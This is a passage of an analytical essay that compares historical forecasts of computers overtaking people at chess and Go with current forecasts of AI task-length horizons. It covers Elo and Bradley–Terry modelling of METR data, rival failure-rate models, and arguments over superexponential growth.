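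The top rating passed 2851 in 2006, so the later two forecasts were less than two years early. The first was about seven years early because it relied on six years of unusually fast progress. Kasparov hadn't reached 2851 by 1995, so a forecaster at the time would have aimed at a lower rating and predicted an even earlier date. Errors in the overall level of the list also shift the forecast dates. The 100 points the SSDF took off its ratings in 2000 equal 1.6 years of progress at this pace.

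### Sonas and the deadlock of 2003

Three years before Rybka, the statistician Jeff Sonas doubted that machines would ever overtake people. In *Man vs Machine* (2003), he examined games between leading programs and people instead of relying on the SSDF's list. A decade earlier, top grandmasters had been about 300 points stronger than the programs, enough to win a 100-game match by about 85 to 15. By 2003 the gap had closed, but the last seven events between machines and players rated 2700 or more had all ended level.

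In his second article for ChessBase, he used 742 games from 15 years to estimate how fast the machines were improving. Their performance rating, which is the rating that would have predicted their score, had risen by about 30 points a year. But when he split the human opponents at a rating of 2550, roughly the boundary of the world's top 200, he found that the machines' recent gains had all come against the weaker group. He concluded that neither side was improving measurably faster than the other, and that they might still be deadlocked in ten years.

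The deadlock lasted about one more year. In October 2004, a special-purpose machine called Hydra and the program Fritz, running on a laptop, each scored 3.5 points out of 4 against top grandmasters in Bilbao, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Rise of the Machines* (2005). ChessBase's *Adams vs Hydra* (2005) reports that Hydra beat Michael Adams, the world's seventh-ranked player, by 5.5 to 0.5 the following June. Princeton CITP's *Chess Computer Crushes Elite Human Player* concluded that "it's time to admit that computers play better chess than people."

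Sonas estimated the gap between machines and people about right, but he misjudged how fast it was changing because he relied on too few games. Suppose he had compared two sets of 20 games against elite players, played two and a half years apart, with half of the games drawn. The typical error in the measured change would be almost 80 Elo points. A machine gaining 30 points a year would have improved by 75 points in that time, so he could easily have missed the gain.

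His third article, *Physical Strength and Chess Expertise* (2003), contains the figures for a better forecast. The machines' performance rating against people was 2444 in 1995–1997, 2647 in 1998–2000 and 2709 in 2001–2003. It rose 265 points in the six years from the middle of the first period to the middle of the last, or 44 points a year. At that rate, the machines would have made up the remaining 142 points to 2851 in 2005. The forecast is 2004 using only the first increase and 2009 using only the second.

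Sonas argued in this article that the SSDF's slope, which he put at 70 points a year, exaggerated programs' progress against people. Searching 17 moves ahead instead of 15 is a big advantage against another program, but it matters less against a person, who doesn't look nearly that far ahead. New programs could also exploit gaps in the opening libraries of old ones. His own data support his argument, showing a smaller but still positive gain of 44 points a year.

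He also thought that people might learn to play better against machines. According to IEEE Spectrum, programmers instead learned to counter the closed positions that people had relied on to make a machine's calculation less effective. Kasparov had meanwhile retired, which lowered the level that machines had to beat.

### Go before AlphaGo

In 2014 a Go program playing a professional usually received a handicap of four stones, according to *The Mystery of Go* (2014), a blog post with long extracts from a Wired article. Four stones close a gap of 3.5 ranks. The Wired writer asked Rémi Coulom, who wrote the Go program Crazy Stone, when a machine would win without a handicap. Coulom guessed "maybe ten years", but said he didn't like to make predictions.

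His guess implies a gain of 0.35 ranks a year, half the average pace since 1997 but close to the 0.4 ranks a year that Zen gained between 2011 and early 2016. At 0.7 ranks a year, the crossing would have come in 2019, and at Grace's rate of about one stone a year, it would have come in late 2017. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016, which required almost two ranks a year. Extrapolating even the long-run trend was therefore the wrong way to forecast the crossing. DeepMind had brought a new method, far more hardware and a larger team, none of which was in the earlier record.

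The philosopher Nick Bostrom seems to have overestimated the gap between Go programs and the world champion. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he put Zen at 6 dan in fast games in 2012 and the rate of progress at about one dan a year, and he thought programs might beat the champion "in about a decade". But computer-go.info treats a 9 dan professional as equal to a 9 dan amateur, which leaves a gap of only three ranks and gives a date of 2015. If the champion was at 10 dan, as gennan later estimated, the date is 2016. Counting every professional grade as a full rank would give roughly a decade, because it is one step from amateur 6 dan to the first professional grade and eight more to the ninth. However, computer-go.info counts each of those eight steps as only a third of a stone.

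In 2007, Feng-Hsiung Hsu, Deep Blue's chief engineer, also predicted that a machine would beat the best human Go players in about ten years. His date was close to right, since Grace puts that milestone in 2017, when AlphaGo beat Ke Jie. But Hsu expected that Monte Carlo techniques wouldn't play a significant role in such a machine, and AlphaGo used Monte Carlo tree search.

After AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, Scientific American's *Computer Beats Go Champion for First Time* reported that many people had expected such a win to be at least ten years away. Brundage objected that nobody had surveyed experts rigorously. Yamashita's 2011 extrapolation was only a year early, and in 2015 the games researcher Michael Bowling told Brundage that superhuman Go would take at most five years. Experts at a gathering about a year before the win had also generally agreed that a concerted effort by Google or another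 company could speed up progress, which was useful information about the slope that no rating list contained.

Just before AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol, Brundage made his own forecast by extrapolating from computing power instead of time. He extended the line relating AlphaGo's rating to its number of graphics processors, which came from DeepMind's tests at two seconds a move, to the equivalent of about five minutes a move, or 150 times the computation. This gave a rating of roughly 3500, about Lee's level, without allowing for any improvement in the software. Brundage warned that the returns might shrink at higher levels but concluded that AlphaGo had a very good chance of winning, and it won 4–1.

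### How sudden is the crossing?

Andy Jones, who ran the Hex experiments, argues in his essay *Horses* (December 2025) that steady progress can suddenly make machines as capable as the people or animals they compete with. Engines improved for generations, then replaced horses within a few decades. In his chess example, computers gain 50 Elo points a year, and a grandmaster who would have won 90% of games against them in 2000 would have lost 90% ten years later.

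These numbers are inconsistent. At 50 points a year, computers would gain 500 points in ten years, enough to take a grandmaster from 250 points ahead to 250 behind and from a score of 81% to 19%. Going from 90% to 10% takes 763 points, or about 15 years at that rate. To do it in ten, computers would have to gain 76 points a year. The SSDF's top rating gained 620 points between 2000 and 2010, including the jump of 2008, and even that would only take the score from 86% to 14%.

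The year 2000 is also too late a start. The machines' performance rating was then about 2647, so a player would have needed a rating of about 3030 to score 90% against them. A grandmaster rated 2500 would have scored 30%. Sonas's figure of 85% for top grandmasters is for about 1993, and Adams scored 8% in 2005. By those figures the swing took about 12 years, although Adams's score comes from six games against a cluster of 64 computers.

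Jones's broader point still holds with a transition of 12 to 15 years. That is less than a third of the time machines took to get from beginner level to the top, but long enough for a grandmaster to anticipate being overtaken.

### The width of the human range

The transition is much shorter for a single player than for the whole human range, from beginners to the champion. AI Impacts found that machines took more than 30 years to cross that range in Go and about 38 in draughts, or checkers (*Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts*, 2020). In the strategy video game StarCraft, they took about 21 years to get from beginner to high professional level, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (2020). Progress was faster on ImageNet, a test of image classification, where programs took only three years to get from the level of an untrained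 person to that of a trained one (AI Impacts, 2020).

The span depends on the starting rating. The table shows how many years it takes to reach Carlsen's record of 2882 from four levels, at 50 points a year. The first three levels are rough figures that AI Impacts quotes, and the last is Sonas's boundary for the top 200.

| Starting level | Distance to 2882 | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Beginner, 800 | 2,082 | 42 |
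| Average player, 1500 | 1,382 | 28 |
| Professional level, 2200 | 682 | 14 |
| World's top 200, 2550 | 332 | 7 |

In a 2015 AI Impacts essay, Katja Grace argues from cases where machines were slow to cross the range of human ability. Chess programs spent about four decades beating increasingly good players, and backgammon programs about two. Machine translation and automatic driving also seemed to be improving gradually at the time. The clearest cases of machines crossing the range quickly were easy or narrow problems such as arithmetic. She infers that general AI would need some time to get from doing the least demanding paid work to doing AI research, and that combining many gradually improving skills wouldn't make this much faster. She allows that general AI could differ from board games if its progress came mainly from better algorithms or more training data rather than hardware.

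Others think the human range is narrow. Bostrom writes that the train of machine intelligence "might not pause or even decelerate at Humanville Station". Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argues that the gap between a mouse and a chimpanzee is much larger than the gap between an average person and Einstein. A machine that took decades to reach the chimpanzee's level might pass every human soon afterwards.

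Brundage's essay gives some evidence for this view. Extra hardware alone took AlphaGo from amateur to professional level, which suggested to him that people occupy "a fairly small band" of possible skill. Programs that play Atari games were close to human level only around 2014 and 2015, and by early 2016 their average score was about six times the human score.

A commenter on Grace's essay points out that the gap between a beginner and a champion reflects differences in both ability and training. To judge how far apart people are in general intelligence, it is better to compare people with equal training. Suppose an ordinary person could reach 2 dan at Go after years of serious study. A 10 dan champion would be eight ranks above that person, but 39 ranks above a 30 kyu beginner. Machines improving by one rank a year would cross the narrower range in eight years instead of 39.

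Machines pass the champion on the same date in both cases, but the warning time differs. If Grace is right, machines will reach beginner level decades before they surpass the best experts. If the relevant range is narrow, machines could go from worse than nearly every trained person to better than all of them in a few years.

A sudden increase in resources can shorten the warning further. At 60 Elo points per doubling of computing power, going from professional level at chess to the human record takes about 11 doublings, and going from beginner level to the record takes about 35. A project that uses 1,000 times as much computing power as its predecessors gains about ten doublings at once, which covers most of the distance from professional level but less than a third of the distance from beginner level. Brundage suggests that if DeepMind had built AlphaGo 10 or 20 years later, hardware alone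 might have taken it from amateur to superhuman in a single leap. Such a leap requires developers who have been spending far less than they could. That was true of Go programmers working alone or in pairs, but an industry that already buys most of the computing power it can get has less room for such a leap.

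## Applying the comparison to the length of tasks AI can complete

Most kinds of work have no world champion to compare AI with and no rating list to extrapolate. The usual substitute is METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI system has a 50% chance of completing. METR has skilled people attempt a set of software tasks, and defines each task's length as the geometric mean of the times taken by those who succeed. It then runs an AI system on the same tasks and fits a logistic curve, the S-shaped curve used in the Elo formula, to the system's success rate against the logarithm of task length. The time horizon is the length at which this curve crosses 50%.

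Forecasters mostly agree that this horizon has grown exponentially. They disagree about whether it will grow faster than that, and some use chess as evidence.

### Task length as playing strength

Jacob Hilton, an AI safety researcher, proposes in *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* that a task's length works like an opponent's strength. A long task has more subtasks than a short one, so it is more likely to include a very hard one. Hilton simplifies by treating the hardest subtask as the only one that matters. As in the random-number game that Jones compared with his Hex results, the task draws n numbers and the AI draws m. The AI completes the task if it has the largest number, so

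chance of success = m / (m + n)

Hilton assumes that n is proportional to the task's length, t. If the AI's time horizon is h, its chance is one half when t equals h, so m must be proportional to h in the same way. The formula becomes

chance of success = h / (h + t)

This is the Bradley–Terry formula, with the time horizon as the AI's strength and the task's length as the opponent's strength. An AI with a two-hour horizon has a two-thirds chance of completing a one-hour task and a one-third chance of completing a four-hour task. Doubling the horizon doubles the odds of success on every task, which is a gain of 120 Elo points. If the horizon grows exponentially, the AI's Elo rating therefore rises in a straight line.

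METR's data offer a test, because the formula specifies how steeply success should fall as tasks get longer. METR's curve has the form

ln(odds of success) = a − b × log2(t)

where t is in minutes. Hilton's formula requires b to be ln 2, or about 0.69, for every system. He ran METR's code and divided each value of b by 0.69, so that the predicted result is 1. The table gives some of his results, with the time horizons that the fitted curves imply.

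| System | Fitted coefficient (predicted: 1) | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.71 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.13 | 37 seconds |
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 0.81 | 5 minutes |
| GPT-4o | 0.82 | 9 minutes |
| o1 | 0.74 | 39 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.01 | 60 minutes |
| People | 0.56 | 93 minutes |

The AI systems' time horizons differ by a factor of about 1,500, but all 14 coefficients that Hilton calculated for them are between 0.71 and 1.13, with an average of 0.86. Hilton expects values slightly below 1, because errors in the estimated task lengths flatten the curve. If the true coefficient were 0.86, doubling the horizon would add 104 Elo points instead of 120, and the Elo line would still be straight. The human coefficient fits the model less well, perhaps partly because it combines people of different skill.

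### A constant rate of failure

Toby Ord explains the same data differently. He treats a long task as a chain of short steps of equal difficulty, all of which the AI has to get right. If the risk of failure is the same in every minute, success decays like a radioactive substance with a half-life of h:

chance of success = 2^(−t/h)

Fogelson and colleagues model a task as a series of separate steps. If each step fails with a small probability e, the AI has an even chance of completing about 0.69/e steps in a row. That is 69 steps at an error rate of 1% and 138 at 0.5%. Error rates typically fall as a power law in computing power, so the horizon should rise as a power law too, as playing strength does in games.

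| Task length | Success under Hilton's model | Success under Ord's model |
|---|---|---|
| One hundredth of the horizon | 99.0% | 99.3% |
| One tenth | 90.9% | 93.3% |
| Half | 66.7% | 70.7% |
| Equal to the horizon | 50% | 50% |
| Twice | 33.3% | 25% |
| Four times | 20% | 6.3% |
| Ten times | 9.1% | 0.1% |

The models are hard to tell apart on short tasks. Both also imply that doubling the horizon roughly halves the failure rate on tasks far below it, so the Elo line is straight there under either model. On tasks far above the horizon, Ord's model gives much larger gains than Hilton's. Under Ord's model, doubling the horizon raises the success rate on a task ten times as long as the old horizon from 0.1% to 3.1%, which multiplies the odds by about 32.

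Hilton thinks Ord's model leaves out an AI's ability to recover from small mistakes, and that his own leaves out failures on subtasks other than the hardest. Ord regards a constant failure rate as a first approximation and suggests modelling a task as a series of subtasks whose difficulty varies at random. Such a model would need more parameters, and Hilton doubts that the data can support them.

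The shortage of data also affects the 80% time horizon that METR publishes alongside the 50% one. In *Thomas Kwa's Shortform*, METR's Kwa calls the 80% figure "kind of fake", because a curve with so few parameters can't fit the two separately. The 80% horizon is always a quarter of the 50% horizon in Hilton's formula and about a third of it in Ord's, so a similar trend in the 80% horizon doesn't independently confirm the trend in the 50% one.

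### METR's record and the Epoch index

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives a doubling time of about 196 days for the record since 2019 and 89 days for the record since 2024. At 120 Elo points per doubling, these doubling times correspond to 224 and 494 points a year, compared with about 50 for chess programs. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) puts the doubling time of METR's 80% horizon at 4.2 months, which corresponds to 344 points a year.

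| System | Released | Time horizon | Elo points above GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 494 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 715 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 719 minutes | 925 |

Between these releases, the gains were about 260, 440 and 420 points a year. Four systems are too few to tell whether the pace increased once and then held steady, as these figures suggest, or is still increasing. The first three horizons come from METR's January table, and in March METR corrected an error that had raised recent values by up to a quarter. Lowering GPT-5's horizon alone by 20% would change the last two rates to about 360 and 500, and the pace would then seem to be still increasing.

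Longer horizons are even less certain. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the current tasks, and METR gives only a lower bound of 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. Similarly, if a chess player wins every game, the results give only a lower bound on the player's rating. Under Hilton's formula, a system with a 64-hour horizon completes 80% of 16-hour tasks, and one with a 128-hour horizon completes 89%. On 20 such tasks, the first system would be expected to complete 16 and the second about 18, a difference that chance could easily produce.

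Epoch AI's Capabilities Index offers a check that doesn't use human task times. It combines results from many benchmarks, much as an Elo rating combines results against many opponents. Its method, item response theory, assigns each AI system a capability and each benchmark a difficulty, and uses an S-shaped curve to convert the difference between them into an expected score. The index is therefore a logarithmic scale like Elo, and Fogelson and colleagues note that it correlates strongly with the logarithm of computing power.

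Epoch's scores for leading systems are 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023, 142.3 for o1 in December 2024 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Scores rose by 9.4 points a year over the first 21 months and 14.1 points a year over the next 21. Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the acceleration to April 2024. Scores have risen in roughly a straight line since then, which supports exponential growth with a single speed-up more than continuous acceleration.

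A steadily rising rating produces an S-shaped win rate against a fixed opponent, so an S-shaped curve in test scores does not by itself show that improvement is slowing. The essay *Large language models are not improving exponentially* concludes from such a curve that it is. The essay also objects to drawing exponential curves through percentage scores. One such curve, for a test of professional work called GDPval, would have passed 100% in April 2026. On the science test GPQA Diamond, scores flattened near the top but still rose from about 12% to 94%, which multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 115 and is equivalent to a gain of about 820 Elo points.

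The essay also suggests that horizons may be growing only because developers let their systems run for longer. This probably explains part of the trend, since the top system on one set of puzzles cost $8.08 per attempt, while a weaker one cost $1.27. However, Fogelson and colleagues cite Ord, who found sharply diminishing returns to longer runs on METR's measure. Running time alone is therefore unlikely to explain a 200-fold increase.

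### Skills for projects of any length

The best-known forecasts of a faster-than-exponential horizon come from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. When METR published its first results, one of the scenario's writers suggested that each doubling might take 10% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes six months, the second takes 5.4 and the third 4.9. Infinitely many doublings would then take a total of 6/(1 − 0.9), or 60 months, so the horizon would grow hyperbolically and become infinite after five years.

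Small changes to this assumption move the forecast by years. *AGI both does and doesn't have an infinite time horizon* reports that the project's forecasting model gives a default date of July 2034 for superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly everything) if each doubling is 8% easier than the last. If every doubling is equally hard, the date is after 2045. With settings chosen to resemble *AI 2027*, the date is December 2027 if each doubling is 15% easier than the last and November 2034 if every doubling is equally hard.

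The main argument for acceleration is that each doubling of task length requires fewer new skills than the last. An AI that can handle one-hour tasks but not ten-hour tasks must lack something that the longer tasks require, such as planning or tracking down subtle bugs. Going from ten-year tasks to hundred-year tasks seems to require far fewer new skills. If AI systems acquire skills at a constant rate, each doubling should therefore come sooner than the last.

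*Are AI time horizons inherently superexponential?* finds this plausible but warns against generalising from people to AI. Employers use week-long trials to choose people for jobs that last years, because success in the trial predicts success in the job. AI systems already pass many such trials but can't do the jobs. METR's day-long tasks also resemble work trials more than an ordinary day's work, so a measured horizon of one week may not mean that a system can complete a week of real work, let alone many consecutive weeks of it.

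Another argument is that a system better than people at everything could complete any task they can, however long, so its time horizon should be infinite. Exponential growth never reaches infinity, so if such a system is possible in finite time, growth must become faster than exponential at some point. *Are AI time horizons inherently superexponential?* argues that this could equally be a reason to doubt that the current trend leads to such a system.

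The definition of the time horizon weakens the argument further. METR counts only the times of people who succeed, and success at very long tasks is rare. Andrew Wiles took about seven years to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, after many other mathematicians had failed. An AI that could complete half of all such tasks would have a horizon of only seven years, but it would probably already be better than any person. An exponential trend could reach that horizon without accelerating.

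### The chess comparison

Hilton doubts that any skills would let an AI complete projects of every length. A project that takes ten million years of human work might be harder than ten separate million-year projects, because someone has to combine the results. He compares the argument for such skills with a similar one about chess. If programs gradually learned the general skills needed to understand how pieces interact, they should need fewer new skills to go from a rating of 3400 to 3500 than from 2400 to 2500. Ratings should then rise faster over time, but the chess record shows no such acceleration.

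A member of the AI Futures Project replied that a rating of 3400 is far above human level and may be near the limit of chess, whereas the argument is about reaching the level of the best humans. In his view, an AI that can do million-year tasks is essentially at that level already. Going from one million years to ten million would be like raising a chess rating from 2799.99 to 2799.991, while going from one hour to ten might add 100 points.

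Under Hilton's formula, both steps are tenfold increases worth 400 points. The disagreement is therefore about how human time corresponds to skill, as it was with the learners with and without a ceiling. Elo ratings can't resolve it because they don't measure human time.

A different measure of chess shows how both sides could be right. One commenter on METR's results imagined recording how long a grandmaster would have to think about each move to beat the best program. That time would have risen steadily until around Deep Blue's victory and then become infinite, even though the programs had not suddenly improved. An AI's time horizon could likewise become infinite without any acceleration in its underlying ability, because extra time no longer helped people do better.

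Hilton answers that an infinite horizon would require perfect reliability. Suppose an AI completes 99% of million-year tasks. Even if a ten-million-year task were just ten of these in a row, the AI would complete only about 90% of them (0.99^10). At 69 in a row its chance of success falls to 50%, so its horizon would be finite, at 69 million years. The member of the AI Futures Project said this was the main argument that made him less inclined to predict an infinite horizon, though he found it hard to believe that a system at the limits of intelligence would almost always fail once tasks reached some length.

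Their disagreement about the data is smaller. After GPT-5's release in August 2025, Hilton argued that forecasters should give no more than about 5% weight to a superexponential curve fitted to METR's results. The recent speed-up had come from reasoning models, which developers train by trial and error to work through a problem before answering. Developers had begun this training with little computing power and could increase that power quickly, but only until the training cost as much as older methods. Hilton advised forecasting one year ahead from the last year's exponential trend, and five years ahead from the last five years' trend. The member of the AI Futures Project agreed that the data barely distinguished the two curves and said his group's reasons were mainly conceptual.

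### Comparing AI with people at every length

*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* (2026) argues that a 50% success rate is the wrong standard, because people also fail more often at longer tasks. On METR's fitted curve, its human testers have only a 22% chance of completing a 16-hour task. The post instead defines a human-relative horizon as the task length at which the AI's curve crosses the human one, so the AI is more reliable than the testers on shorter tasks and less reliable on longer ones. This horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period.

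Hilton's fitted values show why it grows so fast. Setting the two curves equal gives

log2(crossing point) = (AI's a − human a) / (AI's b − human b)

For people, a is 2.55 and b is 0.39. For GPT-4 they are 1.36 and 0.56, which puts the crossing point at about half a second. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet they are 4.13 and 0.70, which puts it at 34 minutes. The crossing point therefore doubled about 12 times in 23 months, or once every 1.9 months, although the 50% horizon of these two systems only grew from 5 minutes to 60.

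As the slopes get closer, the denominator approaches zero and the crossing point rises steeply. Suppose an AI's a is 1.5 higher than the human one. The crossing point is 32 minutes if the AI's b is 0.3 higher, 23 days if it is 0.1 higher, and about 2,000 years if it is 0.05 higher. If the slopes are equal, the crossing point is infinite. An AI with the human slope and an a of 3.5 would have an infinite human-relative horizon but a 50% horizon of only about eight hours.

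The post compares exponential and hyperbolic fits using Akaike weights, which turn AIC scores into shares of support that add up to 1. The hyperbolic curve has a weight of 0.99 for the human-relative horizon but only 0.45 for the 50% horizon. It projects that AI systems will overtake METR's testers at every task length in September 2026. METR thinks the testers had too little incentive to finish long tasks. If people could actually complete 50% or 80% of 16-hour tasks, the projected date would move to December 2026 or April 2027, respectively.

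The post acknowledges that these results depend on which systems are included, and its hyperbolic fits leave out GPT-2 and GPT-3. Adding one new system can also change the measure drastically. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 had basically caught up with the human slope. The horizon in the title is more than 800,000 years, which can happen because two nearly parallel lines cross very far away.

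If Hilton's formula held exactly for both people and machines, their curves would have equal slopes and never cross, so an AI would be worse than people at every task length until it became better at every length. The human-relative horizon is therefore finite only because the data depart from the Bradley–Terry pattern, especially in the unusually flat human curve. It is a reasonable way to ask when AI will outperform METR's testers, but its hyperbolic growth is weak evidence that AI ability is accelerating.

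### Did mathematics break the trend?

In 2026 Hilton raised a possible counterexample to his own view. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, had noticed that AI systems mastered mathematics tests in order of how long their problems take an expert. Problems in GSM8K, a set of school exercises, take about five seconds. Those in MATH, a harder set, take a minute, those in the American qualifying exam AIME take ten minutes, and those in the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) take about 100 minutes. Brown counted roughly one step a year, or tenfold annual growth in the time a problem takes an expert. At that rate he didn't expect AI to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems chosen in 2000, until perhaps 2028, but he says it happened much sooner.

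Hilton asked whether a careful study would confirm that the trend had broken. Doubling an AI's horizon should take about twice as much training, because the AI gets feedback half as often. He had assumed that human task times would grow in step with the AI's horizon, and a clear break in the trend for mathematics would undermine that assumption for other fields too.

A commenter suggested there had been no break, because Brown had underestimated the earlier pace. If reaching a test means scoring about 83% on it, AI systems reached MATH in September 2024, AIME in December 2024 and the IMO in July 2025. That is a hundredfold increase in task length in ten months, or tenfold every five months. Extending this pace to September 2026 gives a horizon of about 1,000 hours, while Brown's pace gives about 25 hours.

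The success rate also matters. The commenter put AI's current success rate on Millennium problems at about 20%, not 83%. Under Hilton's formula, a system can complete tasks about 20 times as long at 20% reliability as at 83%, so 1,000 hours becomes roughly 20,000, or ten years of full-time work. Ordinary exponential growth could therefore account for the surprise, since a change in the success rate can easily look like a change in the trend. The estimate is very rough because it relies on three dates and Brown's guesses about human times.

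Epoch's index for mathematics shows no obvious acceleration either, apart from a possible jump with GPT-6 Astra. Hilton doesn't think this settles the matter. The index might track the logarithm of how much work an AI can do between rounds of feedback, while the time humans need for the same problems grows faster because people find different things hard.

A proper study would have to account for the computing power each attempt used and the problems AI failed to solve. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026) released 722 manuscripts from a single model, but researchers can't calculate a time horizon without also counting the failures. They would also have to choose whose time to measure. Most people could never solve an IMO problem, so by their standard AI already has an infinite horizon. Hilton prefers to measure people competent at each kind of task, and to count the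 whole community's time when many mathematicians have worked on one problem.

### Where the parallel with games fails

The rules of chess have stayed the same throughout the record of computer chess, but METR has to add harder tasks as AI improves. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* puts GPT-5's horizon at 2.3 hours, while METR's table puts it at 3.6 hours after the task set changed. That difference, for the same model, is equivalent to 76 Elo points. Nobody knows how hard the longer tasks of the future will be. A task that takes a human a month might consist of many routine steps or a single difficult proof.

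Faulty tasks can also create a ceiling, much as draws do in chess. If one task in 20 is impossible to complete, no system can have odds better than 19 to 1, so a perfect system would appear to be at most 512 Elo points above even the easiest tasks. A member of METR has said that METR could fit a different curve if it found such faults, which would change the horizons without any change in the AI systems.

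Unlike a chess opponent, a task also can't learn to exploit a program's weaknesses. Chess ratings are estimated from both players' results, whereas METR bases a task's length on human times measured before any AI attempts it. This gives the time horizon a natural unit and a true zero, which Elo lacks, so doubling it has a clear meaning even for someone who rejects Ord's view of chess. But METR's tasks leave out much of what makes real work difficult. People rarely spend months on software without feedback from customers or colleagues, and the tasks include no one to provide it.

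The biggest difference is that AI systems now help build their successors. Lukas Finnveden and his co-authors report METR's estimate that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as it did historically, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. A single doubling of the pace would only make the Elo line steeper. The line would keep bending upwards only if each improvement in AI sped up the next, which Hilton thinks is fairly likely to happen eventually.

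*Are AI time horizons inherently superexponential?* suggests that the effect could be strongest inside AI companies, where projects probably last less than half a year and may be easy to divide into short tasks. An AI could then take over much of these companies' research long before it could manage a ten-year project elsewhere.

Hilton's estimate that doubling the horizon takes about twice as much training corresponds to an exponent of 1, or 120 Elo points per doubling of computing power. In the simple feedback model that Felten used, an exponent of 1 separates growth that stays below exponential from growth that becomes hyperbolic. A small error in the exponent could therefore change the long-run forecast from one kind of growth to the other. The chess record can't narrow down the exponent, because people designed the programs in it.
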